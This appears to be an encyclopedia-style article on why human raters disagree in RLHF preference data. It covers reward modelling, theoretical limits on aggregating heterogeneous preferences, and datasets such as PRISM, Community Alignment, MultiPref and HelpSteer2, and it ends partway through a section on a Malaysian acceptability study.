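# Disagreement among human raters in RLHF preference data

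## What a single reward model does when raters disagree

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. Paid raters, also called annotators or labelers, compare several responses to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF for InstructGPT in 2022, and Anthropic, Google and Meta used it for their own chatbots soon after.

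In the early datasets, two raters who saw the same responses picked the same one about three-quarters of the time, compared with half the time by chance. Researchers still argue about why raters disagree. The cause matters because the standard method gives each response one score, regardless of who is asking.

### From a rater's choice to a reward

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides RLHF into three steps. First, raters compare candidate responses to prompts, producing a preference dataset of prompts, responses and choices. Second, engineers fit a reward model to those choices. The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Third, engineers use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to write responses that score highly, with a penalty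 for drifting too far from the initial model. Laboratories often repeat these steps several times with new comparisons.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had raters use a chat window to ask for help with any text-based task. At each turn, raters saw two responses and chose the more helpful and honest one. In a second version, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. Raters also indicated how strong each preference was. The researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally, so training did not distinguish mild preferences from strong ones.

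In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's raters saw between four and nine responses to a prompt. They scored each response from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice, and then ranked all the responses. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers rather than the raters themselves, so the raters had to guess what the customer wanted.

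To turn choices into rewards, the standard recipe uses the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two responses. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Fitting means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons can determine only the differences between rewards, so adding ten to both leaves the probability unchanged.

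### Sixty against forty

Suppose 100 raters compare A with B, and 60 choose A. The best fit predicts a 0.6 probability of choosing A, which happens when A's reward is ln(60/40), or about 0.41, higher than B's.

Two different populations could have produced this 60/40 split. In one, every rater chooses at random each time, with a 60% chance of picking A. In the other, 60 people always pick A and 40 always pick B. The fitted gap is 0.41 in both cases, and the chance that two randomly chosen raters agree is about the same, 52%. But if the model returns A, 40 people in the second population get a response they would reject every time, while nobody in the first does. Asking the same people again would distinguish the two populations, because raters in the second would repeat their answers, while those in the first would match their own earlier answers only 52% of the time.

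So the reward model does keep a record of how lopsided the vote was. Bai and colleagues checked this on held-out data and found that, for models they trained on helpfulness comparisons alone, the reward gap predicted raters' choices very well. Most of the damage comes in the third step. In theory, the best chatbot under the drift penalty takes the starting probability of each response and multiplies it by exp(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If A and B start out equally likely and β is 1, the chatbot gives A 60% of the time. At β = 0.1 it gives A 98% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02, at which the theoretical optimum practically never gives B. (Real training runs need not reach that optimum.)

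Majority voting discards the split before the reward model is trained. If engineers collect several judgments per pair and keep only the winner, then 60 to 40, 51 to 49 and 100 to 0 all become the label "A". Widening the score gap between the two responses then always improves the fit to that label, even past 0.41, the gap that matches a 60 to 40 split. Only the other comparisons and the limits of training keep the gap from growing.

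The early datasets mostly lacked the multiple labels per comparison needed for a vote. Ouyang and colleagues had a single rater label most comparisons because of cost, and noted that several labels per comparison would help locate disagreements. With only one label, nobody can tell whether raters would disagree about a particular pair.

### What anonymous comparisons cannot reveal

Suppose there are at least two types of user, each with its own rewards, and a designer wants the chatbot with the highest average reward across users. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that, under any continuous model of choice, the designer cannot learn from anonymous comparisons how responses rank on that average, however much data there is. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell had earlier shown this for a simple two-type case, and Procaccia,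 Schiffer and Zhang for the Bradley–Terry model.

A constructed example shows how this can happen. In the first population, everyone has a gap of 0.41 in favour of A, so 60% of choices go to A. In the second, three quarters of people have a gap of 1.38 and choose A 79.9% of the time, while the remaining quarter strongly prefer B, with a gap of −5.81, and choose A 0.3% of the time. Overall, 60% of choices again go to A. But the average gap favours A in the first population (+0.41) and B in the second (−0.42).

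Given unlimited data, the standard method instead ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by how often a random rater would prefer it to a random alternative. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally common types of reader: one strongly favours long summaries, one strongly favours short ones, and one slightly prefers medium. Medium summaries have the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count. The ranking can also depend on which alternatives are in the dataset. Shirali and colleagues found that changing the mix of alternatives could reorder the options in 306 of the 1,519 Pew opinion survey questions they used.

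Even partial information about who gave which answer helps. Two answers known to come from the same person are enough to estimate how far the types of rater diverge on a comparison, which allows a partial correction. A label from every type on every comparison allows exact recovery. But with more than three types, any method that trains the chatbot directly on such labels and gets the right answer has to discard every comparison on which the types disagree. Fitting a reward model for each type and averaging them avoids this, but requires more training and storage.

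The theorem has limits as a guide to practice. It assumes that people who choose more consistently have stronger preferences, so someone who reliably picks A counts as wanting A very much, when they may simply be careful. Averaging is also a choice, and Shirali and colleagues say that a policymaker might reasonably give disadvantaged people more weight. In their own test, ignoring types reduced accuracy only modestly. They relabelled Anthropic's public comparisons as if three invented types of user had judged them by length. A reward model fitted to anonymous labels matched the true average on 89.6% of test pairs, compared with 93.9% for one fitted to labels on which all three types agreed.

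### The argument of Casper and colleagues

Casper and colleagues object more broadly that the standard way of fitting a reward model is "doubly-misspecified". First, even one person's preferences depend on context, change over time, and may not reduce to a reward function at all. Second, they write, "A single reward function cannot represent a diverse society of humans."

As evidence for the second fault, they note that raters often disagree, with reported agreement between 63% and 77%, and cite an earlier study that found distinct clusters in human feedback. The usual mathematical description treats each judgment as depending on one human, the example and random noise. Differences between raters therefore count as noise, and "when preferences differ, the majority wins", possibly at the expense of under-represented groups. In an appendix, they propose a description that draws each rater from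 a population and includes the context of the judgment.

The paper is a survey with no new data, so the empirical part of the claim is only as reliable as the figures it cites, which come from three studies by OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of the figures measure how often raters agree with each other, and others measure how often raters agree with the researchers who hired them.

Researchers report agreement in a few ways. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which two people choose the same response. Cohen's kappa rescales that rate so that 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is full agreement. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction but handles any number of raters, graded scores and missing answers. (If chance agreement is 50%, an agreement rate of 73% is a kappa of 0.46.)

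In the oldest of the three studies, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), raters compared summaries of Reddit posts.

| Study | Task | Rater with rater | Rater with researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries | 72–73% | 73–77% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Customers' prompts | 72.6% for raters who supplied training data, 77.3% for a separate group | – |
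| Bai and colleagues | Open-ended chat | – | About 63% |

The 63% is thus not a measure of how much raters disagree among themselves. It rests on about 320 comparisons, which Bai and colleagues suspected were a poor sample, and they had not selected raters for agreement. Between raters, the range is 72% to 77%. That is still a lot of disagreement, especially as both OpenAI teams hired partly for agreement with researchers. (Screening may not explain much, though. Ouyang and colleagues' separate group skipped the screening test and agreed more.)

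These figures alone do not show that people hold different values. Agreement would be 73% if every comparison split raters 84 to 16, but also if 46% of comparisons were unanimous and the rest were coin tosses. Other results from Stiennon and colleagues suggest that raters disagreed because the comparisons were difficult rather than because their values differed. Even the researchers, who had written the instructions, agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Their agreement fell to about 65% on the hardest comparisons and rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. Taking the most common answer of three raters raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, as it would if some individual answers were mistakes. Raters' values may still differ, since people who discuss a question may just defer to each other. One would also expect values to clash more on some other tasks than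 on summarising Reddit posts.

### Who the raters were

Casper and colleagues also worry about who did the rating. They report that roughly half of OpenAI's raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi and roughly half were aged 25 to 34, and that Anthropic hired a group that was 68% white from an initial population that was 82% white. But OpenAI's figures come from a voluntary survey that 19 people answered, of whom 22% were Filipino and 22% Bangladeshi. Anthropic's percentages describe two separate groups of workers, 28 regulars who received the high-priority tasks and 115 others who mostly did adversarial testing, so the smaller group was not selected from the larger. The basic worry still holds, since neither workforce looks much like the world's chatbot users.

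They class this problem as tractable because a laboratory can recruit and train raters better and still be doing RLHF. They class the single reward function as a fundamental problem, meaning one that could be overcome only with a method that is no longer RLHF. In the 60/40 example, better recruitment might reveal that the true split is 45 to 55. B would then win, but each response would still get one score, and a large group would still prefer the losing response.

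Their stated rationale is the single word "Trivial", and they add that this is "a broader limitation of AI alignment itself" and not one of RLHF in particular. That seems inconsistent with their own definition. A laboratory that fits a separate reward model for each type of user still collects feedback, models rewards and optimises against them, so it is arguably still doing RLHF. But it must decide whose preferences count whenever one chatbot has to serve everybody. Ouyang and colleagues had made the same point the year before, writing that no single system can match everyone's preferences at once, and that models that adapt to particular groups would leave hard decisions about which groups to represent.

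It is less clear how much human comparisons still matter in the newest models. Anthropic wrote that data workers' tasks for Claude 3 included "selecting preferred model outputs", and *Decoding Alignment*, a 2025 survey of how developers set values, found a similar statement for Claude 4. Anthropic's 2026 document on Claude Opus 5 still has a section on crowd workers. But Liu and colleagues now list AI models' judgments and, for tasks with verifiable answers, automatic checks as sources of reward alongside human choices. Disagreement still matters for open-ended requests, because they have no answer to check and an AI judge has to apply somebody's standard.

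### Three explanations for a split vote

Raters might split 60 to 40 on a pair of responses for three main reasons, and all three could apply to different pairs in the same dataset.

One explanation is that people have different, lasting preferences about what a chatbot should say, perhaps along lines of country, politics or age, and would give the same answers next month. Casper and colleagues have this explanation in mind. If it is right, a single reward model does override some people's preferences.

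Raters may also disagree because the task is unclear or their tastes differ. The prompt may be vague, so that raters answer different questions, or both responses may be fine and one merely longer. Agreement also depends on what raters are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall judgment, but 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. In such cases, a clearer question, or a chatbot that asks what the user meant, might help more than a more representative group of raters.

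The last possibility is that raters' answers are unstable, and the same rater would choose differently on another day. Some of the 40 votes for B would then be slips or guesses, and treating them as noise would be correct.

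## Evidence that preferences differ between people, groups and countries

If raters disagree because of lasting differences between them, knowing who a rater is should help predict what they choose. Anthropic's public comparisons cannot be used to test this because they do not identify the rater. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links each judgment to a profile of the person who made it.

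### How PRISM works

The study's 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries and joined through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The UK and US samples roughly matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Quotas elsewhere were meant to prevent any region from dominating.

Everyone first filled in a survey. People largely agreed that a chatbot should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of each at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They were split on whether it should align with their values. Those ratings averaged 54 and varied widely.

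Of the 1,500 people, 1,396 went on to talk to chatbots. They had 8,011 conversations in total, mostly six each. Kirk and colleagues asked each rater for two conversations about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something that people in their community would disagree about. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message. The rater placed each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded the position as a score from 1 to 100, which the rater didn't see. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, offering two responses at each turn.

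Raters in PRISM discussed abortion, gender identity and the Israel–Palestine conflict much more often when they had to pick a controversial topic, and recipes and travel more often when they could pick anything. PRISM is therefore useful for finding clashes of values, but not for estimating how often they happen in ordinary use.

### Different people ask about different things

Kirk and colleagues sorted about 70% of the opening messages into 22 topics and tested whether gender, age, ethnicity, religion and birthplace predicted who raised each one. Eleven percent of the coefficients were significant at the 99% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did. Older people talked more about elections and travel, and people from every other region asked about abortion less than Americans did.

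But most coefficients were not significant. In 84% of the groups of nearly identical messages, the writers were at least as demographically mixed as expected from a random draw.

These are differences in what people ask, not in what they like. They also make PRISM's other results harder to interpret. If raters in Africa and Asia score a model differently, that may be only because they asked it different questions.

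### Rankings that shift with the sample

To rank the models, Kirk and colleagues turned the scores into head-to-head results, counting gaps of up to five points as ties. They then used a random walk between models, which can start at any model. Each step picks a challenger at random and moves to it with a probability equal to the challenger's share of wins against the current model. A model's ranking score is the share of time the walk spends on it.

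The rankings depended on who took part. Llama-7b ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher in Africa, and Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower in the US. The rankings also depended on the subject. Zephyr-7b did well on controversial topics but not in open conversations, and Claude 2 did the opposite.

Some of this movement is probably chance. When the team repeatedly drew 100 people at random, regardless of region, the top ten models scored about the same, because 100 people provide only about 14 comparisons for each pair of models. The team also highlighted each model's biggest rise and biggest fall, and the largest of many noisy shifts will look large even if the groups do not differ. The regional labels can also mislead, since 94% of the "Middle East" group was from Israel.

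A much larger study makes the differences between groups harder to attribute to chance. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the US and UK compare 28 newer models in pairs. Each person picked a topic, sent the same messages to both models for at least three turns, and then chose a winner or declared a tie. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

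Petrova and colleagues estimated the effects of age, politics and ethnicity together, so political differences should not fully explain the age effect. But many of the lower-ranked models had scores too close to tell apart, and Magistral's overall score was close to those of the models ranked nearest to it. A drop of several places can therefore reflect a small change in how much people like a model. People also chose their own topics, so older and younger people may again have been judging different conversations.

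### Choosing a model on other people's behalf

In their last test, Kirk and colleagues examined what happens when one group picks a model for everybody. They drew a random group of raters, selected the existing model with the group's highest average score, and measured how much other people liked that model. They used this as a stand-in for training a new chatbot on each group's feedback, which they did not attempt.

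In the US sample, small groups were more likely than large ones to pick a model that the population liked less. Groups of 100 men made worse choices for the population than mixed groups of 100. Groups of 100 white people seemed to make better choices for the population as a whole than mixed groups did, but they left non-white people worse off, which an average over everyone would hide.

Even the best US model was the rater's top choice in at most 45% of the conversations it appeared in, usually against three others. Kirk and colleagues conclude that we should not expect a single model to satisfy a whole population.

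That conclusion resembles Casper and colleagues' claim about reward models, but the 45% figure is weak evidence for it. If all raters had the same taste and one model wrote the best of the four responses 45% of the time, that model would get 45% of the votes even though no raters disagreed. The comparisons between groups are more informative, but as the team acknowledges, they cannot show whether the groups wanted different things or had different conversations.

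### When people judge the same response

Kirk and colleagues found only 40 identical prompt-response pairs in PRISM that more than one person had scored, and 26 of those had just two raters. For each pair, the highest and lowest scores differed by 35 points on average. Eight people gave the reply "Hello! How can I assist you today?" scores ranging from 21 to 100. Three people gave the one-word answer "yes" to "Does God exist?" scores of 71, 17 and 17.

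By contrast, when two or more models happened to give one person identical responses, that person's scores differed by only 6 points on average. This comparison is weak evidence that people are consistent with themselves and disagree with each other. The identical responses nearly always arrived together, so the rater could see that they matched, and might not give the same score a week later. Many of the shared responses were also greetings, where the 35-point gap between people may mostly reflect how they use a slider, since one person might give a "fine" response 60 and another might give it 95.

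PRISM has other limits. Its raters were all English-speaking online workers, and the sample still leans white, Western and educated. Kirk and colleagues told the models to keep responses to 50 words (they averaged 89), so raters had little chance to disagree about long, detailed answers. The models date from 2023, and their developers had already trained most of them to behave in particular ways.

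Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, avoided the problem of different conversations by giving all raters responses from the same pool of 1,761. The 1,095 raters, from the US and Germany, each judged five responses, so each response had about three raters. All the prompts concerned gender, and many were hostile. The responses came from a model without safety training, which the team sometimes told to answer as a certain kind of person, such as a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. Raters judged five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

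These group differences were statistically significant:

| Group | Compared with | Quality judged | Odds ratio | Share giving a high rating, if half the comparison group would |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxicity | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men | Women | Stereotypical bias | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 | 56% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitivity | 1.28 | 56% |
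| Black raters | White raters | Emotional awareness | 1.44 | 59% |
| Black raters | White raters | Sensitivity | 1.58 | 61% |
| Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | Helpfulness | 0.59 | 37% |

The odds ratio of 0.82 in the first row means that if half of women would call a response toxic, about 45% of otherwise similar men would. That is a smaller difference than Ali and colleagues suggest when they describe men as rating responses "18% less toxic" than women did.

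The table shows seven of the 70 estimated coefficients. Chance alone would make three or four of the 70 significant at the usual 5% level, but several of these seven are much too strong to be flukes. Country made no significant difference to any of the five qualities. National differences could still be larger between other countries or on other topics, since the US and Germany are both rich Western countries and gender was the only topic covered.

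Raters within each group also disagreed a lot. For toxicity, chance-corrected agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.38 among both women and men. Across the political and ethnic groups, it ranged from 0.33 for conservatives to 0.44 for Black raters. If gender or politics accounted for most of the disagreement, people who shared a label should have agreed far more. Giving each demographic group its own reward model would therefore leave much of the disagreement in place. We can't tell from these numbers whether the rest comes from stable personal differences, unclear questions or careless answers.

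Ali and colleagues also report disagreement in 85.3% of cases, but they count any difference on the five-point scale, even between "agree" and "strongly agree". Three raters who all thought a response toxic, and each chose at random between those two options, would be counted as disagreeing 75% of the time. The figure therefore can't be compared directly with the 23% to 28% disagreement in OpenAI's early comparisons.

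### Does it help to keep every rating?

The same team then fine-tuned seven fairly small models on these ratings using direct preference optimization, which trains a chatbot on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. With equal numbers of ratings from each group, models trained on women's ratings wrote less toxic text than models trained on men's, by 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1, as scored by GPT-4o-mini. So even modest differences between groups can affect a model's behaviour.

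Ali and colleagues also found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking a majority vote, and they argue that disagreement is therefore a useful signal. But they do not appear to have equalised the amount of training data. There were 5,475 ratings, which a majority vote reduces to 1,761 labels, one per response.

| Way of combining ratings | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
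| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest point | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One rater at random | 0.146 |
| Only responses with full agreement | 0.039 |

Averaging is a fairer comparison with voting because it also leaves one label per response. It did nearly as well as keeping every label, so the extra data probably explains little of the gap with voting. But averaging also merges the raters' views, so the result is only weak evidence for preserving disagreement.

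In this setup, majority voting may be a bad way to combine ratings. If three raters give a response 2, 3 and 5, no rating has a majority and the method picks one at random. That would explain why voting barely beat using one random rater. Requiring full agreement did worst, but it also threw away roughly 85% of the responses.

### Candidate responses that are too alike

Raters can only disagree about the responses they are shown. Suppose someone tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If raters are shown four responses and all are secular, their choices won't reveal this difference.

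Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), working mainly at Meta, argue in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that this happens often. They used two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. The first runs from traditional and religious values to secular-rational ones. The second runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress personal autonomy.

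The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. Two responses represented opposite values on one dimension, one was balanced, and one was an ordinary response from Meta's Llama 3.3. The researchers excluded choices of the ordinary response, scored the others as 0, 0.5 or 1 on that dimension, and averaged each person's scores.

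In every country, some people fell clearly into each of the four corners of the two dimensions. When 21 models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their averages fell in the secular, self-expressive corner. Zhang and colleagues report that the models' responses matched only 41% of human preference scores, meaning that 41% of people scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring models did. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and some gave more traditional responses in Hindi.

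The survey is good evidence that the models are alike, but weaker evidence of how much people differ. The team chose responses that represented opposing values, so the results cannot show how often ordinary responses divide people. Most people also scored near the middle.

Some of the spread around the middle must also be noise. Only 70% of the prompts concerned these two dimensions, so if those prompts were split evenly, each person's score on each dimension rests on about seven choices. If everyone had picked at random among the three prepared responses, the scores would still have peaked in the middle, and a quarter of people would have scored at least 0.2 away from it.

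The team then tested whether PRISM's responses were varied enough to teach a model these values. They kept the prompts but replaced the human choices with those of a GPT-4o judge, which always picked the response closer to a given value, such as tradition. They trained models on these choices and checked whether the models moved towards that value. With PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 different models, they hardly moved. PRISM may therefore understate how far its raters' values differ, because it rarely gave them a clear choice. (The test concerns only what the responses make it possible to learn, since no human chose between them.)

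Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called negatively-correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. Developers normally generate each candidate independently, so if a model gives a secular answer 95% of the time, all four candidates will be secular about 81% of the time. The team instead asked one model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values". On the everyday prompts, the share of sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival response rose from 30% to 53%. When they repeated the PRISM test with candidates made this way, the fine-tuned models beat the originals in about 70% to 90% of comparisons, up from close to half.

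They used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and the median rater held 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM. For the opening message, three of the four candidate responses come from the request for diverse values and the fourth is an ordinary Llama response. This should make value differences easier to find, but raters will probably also disagree more often than they would over a chatbot's usual responses.

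The Community Alignment dataset has unusually many raters per prompt, with at least ten on each of 2,582 prompts. Zhang and colleagues call it the first preference dataset in which several raters judge the same prompts, and a footnote makes an exception only for DICES, a 2023 dataset of safety judgments. The claim is too broad, since MultiPref and HelpSteer2, both from 2024, also collected several people's judgments of the same responses.

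## Evidence that taste and unclear requests divide raters

People who share a gender, ethnicity or political label still disagree a great deal, so part of the cause may lie in what they are judging. The developers of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 had at first published only one combined label per pair of responses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, released the individual judgments and read through pairs that had split the raters to work out why. (The lead author is Michael Zhang of New York University, not the Zhang of the Community Alignment study.)

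### How often raters split

For MultiPref, 189 people recruited through Prolific judged about 10,000 pairs, with four raters per pair. They marked one response as significantly or slightly better, or called a tie. For HelpSteer2, about 1,000 people in the US rated 12,000 pairs, with three to five raters per pair, and scored each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues converted these scores into preferences by treating a gap of 1 as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

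A pair of responses counts as diverging if raters disagreed about which was better, unless every preference was slight. By this rule, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge.

A pair counts as divergent even if three raters strongly favour A and one slightly favours B. In the test data, both responses had a strong supporter in only 74 of 500 MultiPref pairs (15%) and 69 of 576 HelpSteer2 pairs (12%). Disagreement also becomes more likely with more raters. If each rater had an 84% chance of picking the better response, two raters would agree 73% of the time, as in OpenAI's early studies, but four would be unanimous only half the time. The 39% therefore doesn't mean that MultiPref's raters disagreed more than OpenAI's.

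Kappa was low for both MultiPref (0.268) and HelpSteer2 (0.389). This version of kappa squares the distance between answers, so a disagreement between "A is significantly better" and "B is significantly better" counts sixteen times as much as a disagreement of one step.

Filtering can make raters appear to agree much more in a published dataset than they originally did. HelpSteer2's raters also compared pairs of responses directly, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports a kappa of 0.489 for those comparisons. The team then kept only the three most similar judgments of each pair, dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three were far apart, and dropped another 22% that averaged zero, which raised kappa to 0.878. This is a sensible way to get clean training labels, but the increase in kappa is mostly a result of the filtering.

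### What the disputed pairs look like

Zhang and colleagues worked out ten causes of disagreement from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to about 160%.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
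| Refusal: safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal: the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusal: one response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal: both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes in the responses | 14% | 24% |

One user told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the server in the first person, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited. Both are fair readings of the request. When another user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, raters had to choose between 356 words of considerations and 53 words saying that it depends on the person. A request for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky" produced two poems, and the choice between them was a matter of taste.

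The mix of causes depends heavily on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's collection of harmful requests, which probably explains why refusals were so much more divisive there. The samples are also small, so a figure of 38% from 100 pairs has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

### Reading pairs instead of asking raters

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from "individual predilections" rather than rater error, and that factors such as length, complexity and different readings of the prompt influence more than 75% of it.

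The researchers inferred these causes without asking the raters. Three of them labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Even perfect agreement would show only that the three had noticed the same features. Most pairs of chatbot responses differ in length, whether or not raters disagree about them. To show that length divides raters, the team would need to compare how often it differs in pairs they disagreed on and in pairs they agreed on, and it reports no such comparison.

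The taxonomy also has no category for careless raters. Its "Mistakes" category covers mistakes in the responses, such as a false claim that only some raters catch. In one example, a user asked for an algorithm to find a certain kind of number, and each response named a different algorithm that doesn't do that. If a rater clicked at random, nothing in the text would show it, and a researcher looking for a cause of the disagreement would usually still find something in the text to attribute it to.

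Better evidence on style comes from data that identify the rater. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, estimated how much different features of a response swayed each person in Community Alignment. Raters differed most over paragraphs and bulleted lists, with almost twice as much variation between people as for any other feature. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. In a small study of fiction, *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), comments from the seven raters suggest that they often disagreed because some cared more about a clear narrative and others about emotional immediacy.

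Raters' explanations are more mixed. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which describes a successor to HelpSteer2, 31% of written reasons contained words related to length, but 49% contained words related to correctness. These reasons cover all choices, not only disputed ones, so raters may often cite correctness while usually agreeing on which response is correct.

### Telling raters what the user wanted

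If unclear requests cause disagreement, adding the missing context should reduce it. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested this, starting with 3,580 prompts from collections used to test chatbots. GPT-4o classed 76% of them as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as missing essential information, with some prompts in more than one class. For 1,881 prompts that needed more context, the team generated follow-up questions and answers, about nine per prompt. For "Is coffee good for you?", the context might be that the user has hypertension.

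Three people then compared each pair of responses, with or without this context. The table gives the share of judgments that matched the most common answer for that pair.

| Models compared | No context | Context for raters only | Context for raters and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66.0% | 71.3% | 74.7% |
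| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.3% | 74.0% | 74.3% |

Agreement rose every time, but only the rise from 66.0% to 74.7% was statistically significant. The scores also make agreement look stronger than it was, because a two-to-one split counts as 67%. Three people choosing at random would score 75% if they never chose a tie, and 63% if they chose one a third of the time.

So agreement was close to chance even when raters knew what the user wanted. Malaviya and colleagues had deliberately paired models of similar rank, and many of the responses may have been about equally good. When one response met more of the user's stated needs, agreement was 77% to 83%. In this experiment, missing context seems to explain a small part of the disagreement, and the similar quality of the responses may explain more.

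### Asking the same people a different question

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested whether disagreement comes from the responses or from the way researchers ask about them. They had 33 computer science students judge 720 response pairs from Anthropic's public dataset in two ways, with two students per pair. In one round, the students scored each response separately on a scale of 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses and said which was better and by how much. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

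Overall agreement barely changed. Two students gave the same answer (A, B or no preference) 54% of the time when the researchers inferred their answers from separate scores, and 59% when the students compared the responses directly. But the items that caused serious disagreement were mostly different in the two rounds, with an overlap of 0.25 on a scale where 1 means they were all the same. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the task's design than on the items.

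That may go too far. With only two raters, both can easily happen to agree on a divisive pair, so the overlap would be low even if some pairs were harder than others. If the two sets of disputed pairs were unrelated, the overlap would be roughly 0.11 to 0.15. The observed overlap is higher, so some pairs did divide raters both times.

Another of their results is harder to reconcile with lasting tastes. Each student's answers in the two rounds matched only 60% of the time, hardly more often than two different students' answers within a round. Either the two questions measure different things, or many answers were unstable.

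### Datasets that reward opposite behaviour

The setting also seems to affect what people choose. Movva and colleagues compared seven preference datasets using a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks complicated data into a few recognisable features, in this case ways in which two responses differed. The team used a language model to name each feature and estimated how much the feature changed a response's chance of being chosen, holding length constant.

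On LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots on their own prompts, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset, engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered a response's chance of winning by 14 points. Flippant jokes helped on LMArena and Reddit but hurt in HH-RLHF. LMArena users also liked an informal tone, which PRISM's raters disliked more than any other feature compared.

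HH-RLHF's raters and LMArena's users were doing different tasks, which may explain some of the apparent differences in their tastes. For part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic asked raters to pick the more harmful response, so the data would count against harmful answers even if those raters had the same tastes as LMArena's users. LMArena's users were judging refusals of requests they had made themselves.

Whatever the cause, the labels affect training. Movva and colleagues reversed 1,000 LMArena labels where raters had preferred an answer, often an unsafe one, to a refusal. Training a reward model on the corrected data raised its score on a safety test from 9% to 46%. Random guessing would score 25%. Developers who simply mix LMArena with HH-RLHF train one reward model on contradictory preferences about when to refuse.

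### When several responses are acceptable

Asking raters to pick one winning response can make them look more divided than they are, because someone who likes two responses may still have to reject one. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead let 20 Malaysian participants accept any number of responses. The 107 prompts concerned local issues such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three responses, and three participants judged whether each response was acceptable.

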